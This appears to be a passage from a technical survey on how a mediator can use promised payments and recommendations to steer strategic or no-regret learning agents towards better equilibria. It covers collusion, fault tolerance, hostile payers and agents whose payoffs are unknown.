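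The same check is useful for promises. Agent 1 can tell it has collided with agent 2 because its provider slows down, so the mediator can't deny the debt. In a large population, a payment depends on what many strangers did, so an agent may not be able to tell whether the mediator owes it anything. Escrow reduces the mediator's temptation not to pay, but someone still has to establish what happened. Escrow also ties up the full reserve, so the mediator can't use the same money to back promises elsewhere.

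### Agents that share their winnings

Promises of 10 in the provider game give the agents a good reason to collude. If they follow the mediator's plan, they get 6 and 4, or 10 together. If both pick the fast provider instead, they get 13 and 3, or 16 together. Agent 1 gains 7 and agent 2 loses 1, so agent 1 can easily compensate agent 2. If both pick the slow provider, they get 14 together. In both cases of collusion, the mediator pays 10 and the game goes worse than it would have without promises.

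With the smallest promises, a collision yields a total of 7 on the fast provider and 8 on the slow one. Both are below 10, so the agents have nothing to gain from colluding. More generally, promises are safe against agents that pool their money if no outcome gives the agents a higher total of payoffs and promises than the target does. In this game the mediator can promise agent 1 anything from 1 to 4 and agent 2 anything from 4 to 6. Promising more than the minimum leaves room for some doubt about payment, but not much for agent 2, since even a promise of 6 fails if agent 2's confidence drops below two thirds.

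This matters when several AI agents have the same owner. The owner cares about the total and can move money between the agents, so they don't need to make a deal with each other. A mediator should treat such agents as one player and check their combined payoffs, because an action that is dominant for each agent separately need not be best for an owner who controls both. The case is less clear when agents run on the same underlying model but belong to different owners. They may find it easier to predict each other and agree on a joint plan, but agent 2 still loses 1 by colliding unless somebody compensates it. A shared model is therefore probably less of a worry than a shared owner, although this conclusion rests on arithmetic and not on the observed behaviour of AI agents.

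A mediator with more power can turn the members of a coalition against each other. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives the example of three pirates with 300 coins. If all cooperate, each gets 100. A single pirate who defects changes nothing, but two who defect together can rob the third and get 150 each. Suppose the pirates also have a third option, betrayal, and that a plotter who betrays while the other defects takes all 300 coins. Each plotter would then rather betray than defect, so neither can rely on the other and the plot fails.

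Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can do this for any Nash equilibrium in games with bounded payoffs. For a target without randomisation, the designer gives each agent an extra action, "report". If other agents deviate from the target and only one agent reports, that agent gets more than the best payoff in the original game. The deviators get less than the worst, and agents that stuck to the target keep their payoffs. An agent that reports falsely, or at the same time as another agent, is punished like a deviator. Randomised targets are harder because a deviation can look like a legitimate random choice, so for these the designer lets agents bet on each other's actions.

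In equilibrium nobody uses the new actions, so Geffner and Tennenholtz note that the designer could even bluff about them. But adding actions and punishing agents goes well beyond promising payments. The guarantee also covers only coalitions whose members would betray each other for private gain. If one owner controls two of the pirates, they collect 300 coins in total whether they defect together or one betrays the other, compared with 200 for cooperating, so the owner still robs the third pirate.

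### Agents that make mistakes

Promises that the mediator should never have to pay become expensive when agents make mistakes. In the provider game with the smallest promises, the mediator owes 1 if agent 2 picks the fast provider by mistake and 4 if agent 1 picks the slow one. If each agent errs independently in 5% of rounds, the mediator pays an average of about 0.24 per round. If the promises are 10 instead, the average rises to 0.95. In the stag hunt with 100 agents, a single mistake costs the mediator 49.5.

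When one agent makes a mistake, the others at least have no reason to change their actions, because they are playing dominant strategies. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, one agent's mistake could give the others a reason to change theirs.

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, defines the cases between Nash equilibrium and dominant strategies. In a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium, each non-faulty agent does best by following the plan even if up to k others do something else, whoever they are and whatever they do. This is a Nash equilibrium when k = 0, and every agent has a dominant strategy when k is one less than the number of agents. Faulty agents may be confused or malicious, or may care about something outside the game, and neither the planner nor the other agents know who they are.

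Eliaz then asks what a planner can achieve if it designs the rules of the game but does not know the agents' preferences. With n agents, the planner can reach its chosen outcomes despite k faulty ones if n is at least three and k is less than n/2 − 1, such as one faulty agent among five or three among ten. The planner's goal must also satisfy two conditions. First, no single agent can veto an outcome that all the others like best. Second, the goal must satisfy k-monotonicity, which restricts how the chosen outcome may change when preferences change and becomes stricter as k rises. The result must also be acceptable after the faulty agents have acted, which is a demanding requirement. *Safe Implementation* (2023) relaxes it by letting the planner specify a wider set of tolerable outcomes for when someone deviates. Its conditions are mild in some important economic settings but very demanding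 when agents' preferences can vary widely.

### Letting the deviator pay

A mediator that can charge agents as well as pay them does not need a reserve. In *Fair, Individually Rational and Cheap Adjustment* (Polevoy and Dziubiński, 2022), a lone deviator pays a fine directly to the agent that complied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator pays it slightly more than 2. This leaves the defector with less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating, and the cooperator with more than the 1 it would have got by defecting as well. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant. When both players cooperate, neither they nor the mediator pays anything, whereas a mediator limited to making payments would have had to spend 4.

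The transfers add up to zero at every outcome, so the mediator pays nothing even when an agent makes a mistake. Colluding against the mediator is pointless because the scheme never adds money to the group. Two agents with one owner would pick the outcome with the highest welfare before transfers.

Polevoy and Dziubiński add two constraints. An agent that complies must never lose from the scheme, and the scheme must treat the agents equally, so that the transfers to each agent have the same sum over all possible outcomes. Equal treatment can mean larger fines. In the provider game, a fine just above 1 would protect agent 1 from agent 2's deviation, but protecting agent 2 takes a fine above 4, so both fines must exceed 4. They prove that, for two players, no scheme that meets these requirements moves less money than theirs. The mediator doesn't need to know the exact payoffs, because it can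 set the fines from an upper limit on how much an agent could change its own payoff by changing its action.

The difficulty is collecting the fines. Agent 1 would earn 2 from a collision on the slow provider but owe more than 4, so it would need other funds to pay. In effect, the agents, rather than the mediator, hold the reserve.

### When the players make the promises

The agent that promises payments can also be a player in the game, a case studied since 2010 as "internal implementation". In the provider game, agent 1 could promise agent 2 a payment of 4 if both pick the slow provider. Slow then becomes dominant for agent 2, so agent 1 can pick the fast provider and get its best payoff of 6. Agent 1 owes the payment only if it also picks the slow provider, so it runs little risk. But agent 2 could make the same promise to agent 1. If both do, the payments cancel out and the agents are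 back in the original game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual promises work better. Suppose each player promises the other 2 for cooperating. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 3 by either cooperating or defecting, but against a defector, the player gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and when both cooperate the two payments of 2 cancel. The players need only a way to make their promises binding, instead of an outside budget of 4.

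Players who can promise anything, however, may use that power against each other. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with a version of the game of chicken:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Welfare is highest, at 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. But player 1 can promise player 2 a payment of 20 if that outcome occurs. If player 2 goes straight, swerving would now leave player 1 with −19, which is worse than the crash. Player 1 is therefore certain to go straight, so player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, and welfare falls to 2.

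Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to limit how much players can promise at a time. In each round, every player may commit, for each outcome, to pay other players or destroy a small, capped amount. The commitments are public and binding, and another round follows only if everyone agrees. In their example, two players each choose A or B. They get 0 each if both choose A, and −2 each if they choose differently. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. In each of six rounds, player 1 commits to pay player 2 a further 1 if both choose B. Their payoffs from both choosing B become 4 and 3, and both players choose B.

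If player 1 stopped early to keep more for itself, player 2 would go back to A, and both would get 0. This threat works because the cap is too small for anyone to destroy the original equilibrium in a single round. Geffner and colleagues prove that, starting from almost any equilibrium, players can reach the highest possible welfare and divide it in any way that leaves each of them better off. This takes more rounds when the cap is smaller.

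The theorem establishes that such an equilibrium exists, but the players still have to find it and agree on the split. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as equal shares. Someone also has to enforce the commitments, so the players may still need an outside party to act as an escrow agent, though not to supply money. If a mediator that makes promises of its own provides this service, agents can also use binding payments to each other to collude against it, as the two agents in the provider game would if the mediator promised 10.

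### Hostile payers

In *Manipulation in Games* (2007), Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues studied payers who want to do harm mainly through credible promises of payment. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. They measure a hostile payer's power by the fall in welfare minus twice what it pays, because such a payer dislikes both losing money and seeing the agents receive it. The police commander who gets two robbers to confess scores 2, because welfare falls from 2 to 0 and he pays nothing. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a hostile payer has nothing to do because rational players already choose the worst outcome.

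Reserves can favour the attacker. With 100 hunters, protecting the stag hunt takes a reserve of 49.5, but an attacker can ruin it with 0.5. The attacker promises 1/2 to any hunter who goes after hare while the other 99 all go after stag. Hare then pays 1 in that case, the same as stag, and more than stag in every other case. All 100 hunters go after hare, and the attacker owes nothing. A reserve of 0.5 is enough because at most one hunter could ever meet the condition for payment.

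Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes an attack of this kind on blockchain systems and credits it to Andrew Miller, who aimed it at SchellingCoin, a scheme that pays voters for agreeing with the majority about some fact. If the reward is 1, the attacker promises slightly more than 1 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. A vote for the false answer now earns 1 if it wins and slightly more if it loses, so everyone votes for it and the attacker pays nothing. A forum post, *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, describes a Bitcoin version with a promise of 25.01 bitcoins, and points out that smart contracts, programs that pay out automatically, make such odd commitments possible.

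The attacker needs a reserve of a little over 50, since up to 50 voters could be on the losing side. Voters who can share money could force the attacker to spend that reserve. If 51 of them vote for the true answer and 50 for the false one, the true answer wins, and together they collect slightly more than if they had all voted for the false one. Preventing agents from sharing money protects a friendly mediator's reserve, but it would also remove this defence against an attacker.

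## Steering agents that learn by repetition

The theory of promises assumes that agents recognise a dominated action and never choose it. Many software agents instead try actions, see what each one earns and do more of what worked. Two such agents may collide thousands of times before each settles on a provider. A mediator that has promised compensation for collisions has to pay for many of them, which can cost a lot even if the same promise would cost nothing with perfectly rational agents.

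### Regret and the steering problem

Regret measures how much more an agent would have earned by playing its best single strategy in every round, with the other agents' moves unchanged. Suppose agent 1 has played the provider game 100 times, and agent 2 picked the fast provider in 60 rounds and the slow one in 40. Always picking the fast provider would have earned agent 1 60 × 3 + 40 × 6 = 420, and always picking the slow one would have earned it 320. If agent 1 earned 390, its regret is 30, or 0.3 per round.

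A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round goes to zero over time, though its total regret may keep growing. Simple algorithms achieve this whatever the other agents do. One of them, multiplicative weights, picks actions at random in proportion to their weights, then raises each action's weight according to what that action would have earned in the round. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the total regret of such algorithms after T rounds is roughly √T. Over a million rounds that is about 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

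Low regret does not guarantee a good result. If everyone hunts hare in a stag hunt, no hunter has any regret, because a hunter who went after stag alone would have caught nothing. Zhang and colleagues plot a stag hunt between two learners from four starting points, and the learners end up at the worse equilibrium from three of them.

The steering problem is to move such learners to a better equilibrium with payments that shrink over time. The agents play the same game for T rounds, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the target is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. In each round the mediator sets non-negative payments up to a cap. It knows the game and an upper limit R(T) on the agents' regret, which is now calculated with the payments included, but it does not know how the agents learn.

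The mediator succeeds if the average payment per round to each agent and the directness gap both go to zero as T grows. The directness gap measures how far the observed outcome frequencies are from those at the target. In a single-step game, it is twice the share of rounds in which anybody deviated.

### Why a fixed total is not enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the mediator's total budget F is fixed regardless of the number of rounds, no value of F is enough to steer every no-regret learner.

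The proof uses a coordination game in which two agents each choose A or B. Say both get 1 if they both choose B, 1/2 if they both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. The mediator wants both to choose B. For the first F² rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the game with the payments on offer. After that, they check the mediator's offer before each round and both choose A if doing so is still an equilibrium. If it isn't, the mediator must be offering one agent more than 1/2 to choose B while the other chooses A, because switching alone would otherwise lose that agent 1/2. The agents then play a combination of actions for which the mediator must pay more than 1/2.

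The mediator can afford this fewer than 2F times. Once the money runs out, the agents choose A forever. With F = 10, they choose something other than A in at most 100 + 20 = 120 rounds, even if the game lasts a billion rounds.

These agents are still no-regret learners. They incur no regret in rounds when they play an equilibrium and at most 1 in each round when they collect money, on a scale that Zhang and colleagues adjust for the size of the payments. Their total regret is therefore at most 2F, and because they start collecting only after F² rounds, it never exceeds 2√T.

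Such agents are contrived, since they have to know the mediator's budget and cooperate to exhaust it. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every no-regret learner, but many real learners may be easier to steer.

This is consistent with the earlier result that every equilibrium has a price of zero, because that result assumes agents never play dominated actions. A no-regret learner may play them in a shrinking share of rounds. If that share shrinks like 1/√T, the number of such rounds still grows without limit, and the mediator may have to pay in each of them. With learners, only the average payment goes to zero, while the total keeps growing.

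### A payment rule for one-step games

For games in which all agents move once and at the same time, Zhang and colleagues solve the steering problem with a simple rule. Let qⱼ be the probability with which agent j plays its target action. The payment to agent i is

pᵢ = qᵢ × (α + 1 − the product of qⱼ over all other agents j)

Because of the factor qᵢ, the agent earns money only by playing its target action. α is a small bonus for doing so. The rest of the bracket is the probability that at least one other agent deviates, and it insures the agent against this. If nobody randomises, an agent that plays its target action gets α when all the others comply and 1 + α when at least one doesn't.

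In the provider game, the payoffs run from 2 to 6, so subtracting 2 and dividing by 4 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. With agent 1 on the fast provider and agent 2 on the slow one as the target, and a bonus of 0.1, the payoffs including payments are:

| | Agent 2 picks fast | Agent 2 picks slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks fast | 1.35, 0.25 | 1.10, 0.60 |
| Agent 1 picks slow | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.10 |

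Each agent's target action is now better than its alternative by at least 0.1, whatever the other agent does. This holds in any game on this scale. If the others comply, the target action is already a best response, and the bonus puts it ahead by α. If somebody deviates, the target action could be up to 1 worse than another action, and the insurance makes up that difference.

The bonus is necessary because a no-regret learner, unlike the agents in the one-shot theory, may keep playing an action that ties with the best one.

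To apply the rule, the mediator only has to know the range of the payoffs and that the target is an equilibrium.

The bound on payments follows from the margin α. Let δᵢ be the share of rounds in which agent i does not play its target action. Each of these rounds costs the agent at least α compared with always complying, so its regret is at least α × T × δᵢ. Regret is also limited from above. Zhang and colleagues state R(T) for payoffs between 0 and 1, and with payments of up to 2 added, 4R(T) is a safe limit. Summing over n agents gives

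δ₁ + … + δₙ ≤ ε/α, where ε = 4nR(T)/T

The share of rounds in which any agent deviates is at most this sum, so the directness gap is at most 2ε/α. Each agent receives at most α in every round, plus 1 in the rounds when another agent deviates, so its average payment is at most α + ε/α. A larger bonus makes the agents comply sooner but costs more per round. Setting α = √ε balances these effects and keeps both the average payment and the directness gap at most 2√ε.

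For two agents with regret of √T, ε is 8/√T. This gives the following bounds if the mediator chooses the bonus to suit the number of rounds:

| Rounds | Bonus | Average payment per agent, at most | Total payment per agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.283 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.089 | 0.18 | 179,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.028 | 0.057 | 5.7 million |

Running a hundred times as many rounds lowers the bound on the average by a factor of about 3 and raises the bound on the total by a factor of about 32. Half of each bound comes from the bonus, which the mediator keeps paying after the agents have learned to comply.

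Whether steering is worth the money depends on how long the game lasts. In the original units of the provider game, payments over a million rounds are at most about 1.43 per round for both agents together. The agents miss the target in at most 9% of rounds, so average welfare is at least 9.46. If they would otherwise have randomised, with an average welfare of 7.2, the gain is at least 2.26 per round, which exceeds the payments. For 10,000 rounds, the bound on payments rises to about 4.5 per round, while the gain cannot be more than 2.8. Actual payments may be much lower, since Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten their constants, but the bound does not guarantee that steering is worth the money in such a short run.

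A cap on what the mediator may offer per round is much less of an obstacle than a fixed total, because the rule never offers an agent more than 1 + α in any round, however long the game lasts.

### Games with several steps

In a game with several steps, the mediator could treat each full plan of play as a single action and use the one-step rule, but the number of plans quickly becomes unmanageable. An agent with 20 decisions between two options has about a million plans. Practical learning algorithms for these games adjust the choice at each decision point instead of comparing whole plans. They need payoffs that are linear in the probabilities of the agent's sequences of moves, and the one-step rule does not give such payoffs in games with several steps.

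Zhang and colleagues therefore use a different rule for a mediator that sees each agent's full strategy. The payment to agent i has three parts:

- a bonus, scaled by α, for following the target plan;
- the difference between what the agent's plan would have earned if all the others had followed the target and what it earns against their actual plans;
- an amount that keeps the payment from being negative.

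The second part compensates the agent for the other agents' mistakes. Suppose agent 1 picks a provider first and agent 2 responds, and the target is for agent 1 to pick the fast provider and agent 2 to take whichever is free. If agent 2 plans to pick the fast provider whatever agent 1 does, then on the scale from 0 to 1, agent 1 would get only 0.25 from the fast provider and 0.5 from the slow one. The mediator pays agent 1 an extra 0.75 for picking the fast provider, which raises its total to 1, the same as if agent 2 had followed the target. Agent 1 can then learn to follow the target without waiting for agent 2 to learn.

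The second part of the payment is negative when another agent's deviation helps agent i. The mediator can only pay agents, not charge them, so it adds an amount just large enough to keep the payment from falling below zero. This amount is the same whatever agent i does, so it costs money but does not affect the agent's choice.

The average payment and the directness gap are each at most 3 × |Z| × √ε, where |Z| is the number of ways the game can end. This bound shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), as in one-step games, but it is larger. The provider game with two moves in sequence has four possible endings, so the bound is 1.07 for a million rounds, which is more than the largest payoff in the game, and 0.34 for a hundred million rounds.

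Unlike the one-step rule, this one requires the mediator to know the agents' payoffs. The mediator must also see what the agents would have done in situations that never arose. A mediator that sees only the path of play needs a different rule, with a much higher cap.

### Recommendations and randomised targets

When the best equilibrium involves randomising, payments alone cannot always hold learners there. Zhang and colleagues prove this with another coordination game. Two agents each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. A third party who makes no decisions loses 10 whenever they match. Welfare is −8 after a match and −2 after a mismatch. In the best equilibrium, both agents toss fair coins, so they match only half the time and average welfare is −5.

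Suppose the agents have no regret because they always play an equilibrium of the game with the payments included, and they randomise only if every equilibrium requires it. If the payments are small, matching remains an equilibrium, so the agents match every time. The mediator can make a particular mismatch an equilibrium only by paying each agent at least 2 every time. It could also design payments under which every equilibrium involves randomising, but then it must promise one of the agents more than 2 at both mismatches. In every case, the mediator either gets too many matches or keeps paying substantial amounts.

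Steering agents to a randomised equilibrium is difficult because each agent there is indifferent between its actions. An agent's payment for randomising is the average of its payments for the separate actions, so the mediator can't pay it more for randomising than for the best-paid action.

For the one-shot case, Monderer and Tennenholtz found a solution, which they call an implementation device, that works even if the mediator sees only actions. The mediator randomly draws an action for each agent, using the equilibrium probabilities, and privately recommends it. If everyone follows their recommendations, the mediator pays nothing. If anyone does not, it pays 2M + 1 to each agent that followed its recommendation, where M is at least as large as the absolute value of any payoff in the game.

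When the others follow their recommendations, an agent does best to follow its own, because the recommendations come from an equilibrium. If another agent deviates, the agent could gain at most 2M by ignoring its recommendation, which is less than the promised payment. Following is therefore a dominant strategy, and the mediator never has to pay what it promised. In the provider game M is 6, so the promise is 13. The mediator can easily check whether an agent took the recommended action, even though it can't tell whether an agent used the right odds.

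The device also works if the mediator draws the recommendations jointly. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. A mediator draws a combination from it and tells each agent only its own action, and each agent does best to follow if the others do. The coin toss that decides which agent gets the fast provider is an example. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that every correlated equilibrium has a price of zero with a suitable device.

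Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to learners by treating recommendations as part of the game. In this enlarged game, "follow every recommendation" is a strategy without randomisation. If the recommendations come from a correlated equilibrium, it is also a Nash equilibrium for every agent to follow them. The mediator can then use the earlier payment rules, paying agents a bonus for following recommendations and compensating them when others don't. The bounds shrink at the same rates as before.

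In games with several steps, the enlarged game could become enormous because the mediator needs advice for every possible history of disobedience. Zhang and colleagues limit its size by having the mediator stop advising once two agents have disobeyed. The number of endings is then at most the cube of the original number. The bound depends directly on this number, so steering can still take far more rounds.

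#### Advice from a better-informed mediator

Recommendations can do more if the mediator knows something that the agents don't. The targets it can then reach are called Bayes-correlated equilibria. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who repeatedly decide whether to invest. Only the mediator knows whether conditions are good or bad, and it sends the players a public signal.

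Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely. When both players invest, each gains 2 in good conditions and loses 4 in bad ones. A player that stays out gets 0. If the mediator advises investing in all good rounds and half of the bad ones, two thirds of the rounds with this advice are good, so players who both follow it break even on average. If the mediator gives the advice slightly less often in bad rounds, each player does better by following it than by staying out, as long as the other follows it too. Advice can thus sustain joint investment in nearly 75% of rounds.

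Signals alone cannot get both players to invest in every round, because players who always invest lose an average of 1 each per round and no signal changes that average. The mediator would have to pay each of them at least 1 per round for as long as the game lasts. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove more generally that when the target is not an equilibrium, even advice combined with vanishing average payments can fail, and the mediator needs a constant payment per round. This matches the one-shot theory, in which only equilibria can be implemented at no cost.

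For Bayes-correlated equilibria, a comparison of methods shows that advice alone can fail, and so can vanishing payments alone. Combining them works because the advice makes the target an equilibrium and the payments make the learners settle on it.

#### Finding the target while steering

A mediator may have an objective, such as the highest welfare, but no particular target. It can first compute the best equilibrium and then steer towards it. In games with several steps, finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard under the usual definitions. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) shows that the problem becomes tractable if agents can also report to the mediator, and the mediator remembers the reports and uses them when it advises others. The calculation becomes easier because the hard part was working out the best advice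 for a mediator that forgets.

Zhang and colleagues also let the mediator search for the best equilibrium while it steers. The mediator runs its own no-regret algorithm to choose how it gives advice. The algorithm rewards advice that serves the objective and penalises advice that the agents would gain by disobeying. If the mediator sees full strategies, the average payment, the directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium all shrink at a rate of T^(−1/6), where T is the number of rounds. Leaving constants aside, they fall to 0.1 after a million rounds, compared with about 0.03 when the mediator knows the target from the start. The method works even if the mediator does not know which deviations the agents can make.

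Yorulmaz and Başar showed that a mediator can steer agents this way in games with several steps after seeing only the path of play, under an extra assumption about how the agents learn. This had been an open question.

### Agents that learn by other rules

A guarantee for all no-regret learners has to hold even for agents that are as hard to steer as their regret bound allows. A mediator that knows more about how its agents learn can often pay less to steer them.

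*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and current payoffs. The paper argues that this is often more realistic than assuming agents keep their regret low, which usually requires careful use of the whole history, because people rely heavily on recent experience. For a common learning rule of this type, it proves that a mediator can bring the agents as close as it likes to any strategies it chooses, given enough time and a high enough cap on payments. The target need not be an equilibrium, but the result covers only where the agents are at the end. If the target is not an equilibrium, they will probably drift away from it once the payments stop.

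A fixed total of payments can be enough to steer such agents. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, two agents get 5 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both gather food. If only one hunts, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Hunting is the better choice when the other agent hunts with probability above 2/3. Once both agents are above that threshold, this kind of learning leads them to the equilibrium where both hunt, and the mediator can stop paying. The agents in the impossibility proof would have gone back to the worse equilibrium as soon as the money ran out.

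How much to pay depends on how fast the agents learn. Huang and colleagues trained one payment strategy for slow learners, one for fast learners, and one for agents whose learning speed is uncertain at first, with an estimate that is updated from their behavior. They tested all three over 500 steps from 25 starting points, and counted a run as a success if the agents ended very close to the best outcome.

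| Payment strategy | Slow learners: success rate, total cost | Fast learners: success rate, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for slow learners | 99%, 10.6 | 100%, 8.2 |
| Trained for fast learners | 13%, 7.6 | 100%, 5.6 |
| Updates its estimate | 87%, 10.5 | 99%, 6.1 |

Paying too little was the worse mistake, since it wasted most of the money spent on slow learners. Moving both agents from gathering to hunting raises welfare by 6 per round, so two rounds of full cooperation are enough to cover the cost of even the most expensive strategy.

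This method requires a list of candidate learning rules that includes the right one. Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024) do without a list in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*. Their mediator makes small random changes to the incentives, observes how the agents respond and fits a formula to the observations. Four to eleven observations were enough in their main examples, because the mediator only considers formulas in which probabilities stay valid and agents tend to move towards better payoffs. The mediator then plans a few steps ahead, applies the first step of the plan and plans again.

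In a stag hunt from 100 starting points, this brought the agents almost exactly to the better equilibrium, at an average cost of about 50. The same planner with a small neural network as its model of the agents spent about 1,090 and mostly failed. The mediator also steered agents towards a randomised equilibrium, without giving any advice, in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Unsteered learners circle this equilibrium without settling. Steering was far from perfect, leaving their final probabilities off by about 0.1 on average. This result is compatible with the proof that payments alone can fail at randomised equilibria, because that proof allows agents to jump to any current equilibrium. Agents that follow a fixed, smooth rule move gradually, so the mediator can keep correcting them.

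A mediator cannot model each agent separately in a very large population. Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, treat the agents as interchangeable and base payments on how the whole population is distributed over situations and actions. Their mediator starts without knowing the agents' payoffs or how actions change the situation, so it must adjust payments as it learns. This requires the stronger assumption that agents have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole run. Otherwise, an agent that did well early on could ignore new incentives for a long time and still have low regret overall. Under this assumption, the average distance from the best outcome goes to zero. Average payments approach those of a baseline that makes the target an equilibrium by offsetting the agents' reasons to leave it, so they do not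 always go to zero.

In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the agents' actions jointly affect a shared system, and a planner announces incentives meant to keep the system near a social target without too much effort from the agents. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) studies how far one participant can steer the other learners through its own moves, without payments. This could matter where nobody has the authority to change the payoffs.

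Agents may also learn to exploit the mediator. Huang and colleagues simulated a mediator trying to get ten agents to choose the same action. Some of the agents were "avaricious": they learned more slowly when payments were high, which prolonged the payments. At low payments they behaved just like the others, so the mediator could identify them only by offering more. With three possible types per agent, there were 59,049 possible combinations of types. A mediator that deliberately chose its test payments identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, and then steered the group about as well as one that had known the types from the start. With random test payments, identifying the types took more than 300 steps.

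## Paying agents whose goals are unknown

The price formula and most of the steering rules require knowing the agents' payoffs. But a platform may log everything its agents do without knowing what each action is worth to the firms behind them. For some targets, no budget is large enough to make up for not knowing the payoffs. In other cases, the mediator can learn them from how agents respond to its offers, but this takes many rounds, and the mediator has to pay in most of them.

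### A target that no budget can reach

Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which agent 1 is one of two types, and only agent 1 knows which. Call them reluctant and willing. Both choose between the actions U and D, and the mediator wants the reluctant type to choose U and the willing type to choose D. These choices are part of an equilibrium, so a mediator that knew the type could make them dominant for free. It would only have to insure agent 1 against L, an action that agent 2 does not take in equilibrium. If agent 2 plays L anyway, agent 1's payoffs are:

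| Agent 1's type | Payoff from U | Payoff from D | Action the mediator wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 0 | 7 | U |
| Willing | 5 | 4 | D |

Suppose the mediator in this case pays x for U and y for D. The reluctant type chooses U only if 0 + x ≥ 7 + y, so x − y must be at least 7. The willing type chooses D only if 4 + y ≥ 5 + x, so x − y must be at most −1. No payments satisfy both conditions. A larger budget does not help, because only the difference between the payments affects the choice.

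Asking agent 1 for its type does not help either. Suppose the mediator pays it a if it reports being reluctant and plays U, and b if it reports being willing and plays D. Then a − b must again be at least 7 for the reluctant type and at most −1 for the willing type, which is impossible.

The mediator wants only the type that likes U less to play it, but any payment that persuades this type also persuades the other. The opposite assignment would need no payment. A platform could face this problem if it wanted only some firms to run a costly safety check. If the firms that most need the check also lose the most by running it, a reward large enough to persuade them will also attract all the others.

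### Auctions in which the form of a bid is enough

Monderer and Tennenholtz found an exception in combinatorial auctions, which sell several goods at once and let bidders bid on bundles. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions they consider, each bidder reports a value for every bundle, and the auctioneer allocates the goods to maximize the total reported value. In the basic version, each bidder pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value the others receive. Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, but it takes a lot of work, since 20 goods form more than a million bundles.

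Bidders can simplify their reports by giving their true values for only some bundles. With four goods a, b, c and d, these might be ab, cd and abcd. For any other bundle, they report the value of the most valuable listed bundle inside it, so they report the same value for abc as for ab. Reporting this way is an equilibrium if the goods left over from any listed bundle also form a listed bundle, and any two listed bundles that do not overlap combine to form a listed bundle.

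A mediator that wants everyone to bid this way cannot tell whether a bidder reports its value for ab honestly. It can only check the form of the bid, for example whether it gives abc the same value as ab. The mediator promises each bidder a large payment if that bidder's bid has the right form and somebody else's does not. All bidders then use the right form, so the mediator pays nothing.

A bidder could still lie within the form. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that it gains nothing by lying if the auction is frugal, meaning that it never gives a bidder goods that add nothing to the value of its bid. In a frugal auction, a bidder can win only the bundles it lists, and an honest bid gives its true values for those bundles, so the usual argument for honesty applies. The argument can fail if the auction is not frugal. In their counterexample, an honest bid in the right form wins ab, worth 1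 to the bidder, while a false one wins abc, worth 1.1, and the bidder pays nothing either way.

The mediator succeeds here because it wants the same form from every type, and the auction's rules reward honesty within that form. Where the existing rules do not reward honesty, checking the form would not be enough.

### Why trial prices fail with agents that remember

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how a mediator can use payments to find out what agents want when they play repeatedly.

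If agents never play dominated actions, the mediator can learn how much they prefer one action to another by trying different payments. Suppose that in the provider game it pays agent 2 enough to keep it on the fast provider. Agent 1 then gets 3 on the fast provider and 4 on the slow one, but the mediator does not know this. Agent 1 accepts a payment of 2 for picking the fast provider but refuses 0.5, so the mediator learns that the difference between agent 1's two payoffs is between 0.5 and 2. Each further offer in the middle of the remaining range halves that range.

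A no-regret learner may respond to old offers as well as the current one. Suppose the mediator pays agent 1 a bonus of 3 for using the fast provider for 1,000 rounds, which puts that provider ahead by 2,000 in total. The mediator then cuts the bonus to 0.2, which makes the fast provider worse by 0.8 per round. An agent that picks whatever would have earned the most so far stays on the fast provider for another 2,500 rounds. It has no regret at any time, but the mediator would conclude that 0.2 was enough.

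### Learning from average payments

Zhang, Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by having the mediator act as if it were playing a zero-sum game against the agent, in which it loses whatever the agent earns, including payments. On a scale where the agent's payoffs differ by at most 1, the mediator must offer payments between 0 and 2 that average 1 across the agent's actions. Its best strategy is to make all actions equally good for the agent, because the agent would find and exploit any better one. To do this, it pays more for actions with lower payoffs, by exactly enough to make up the difference.

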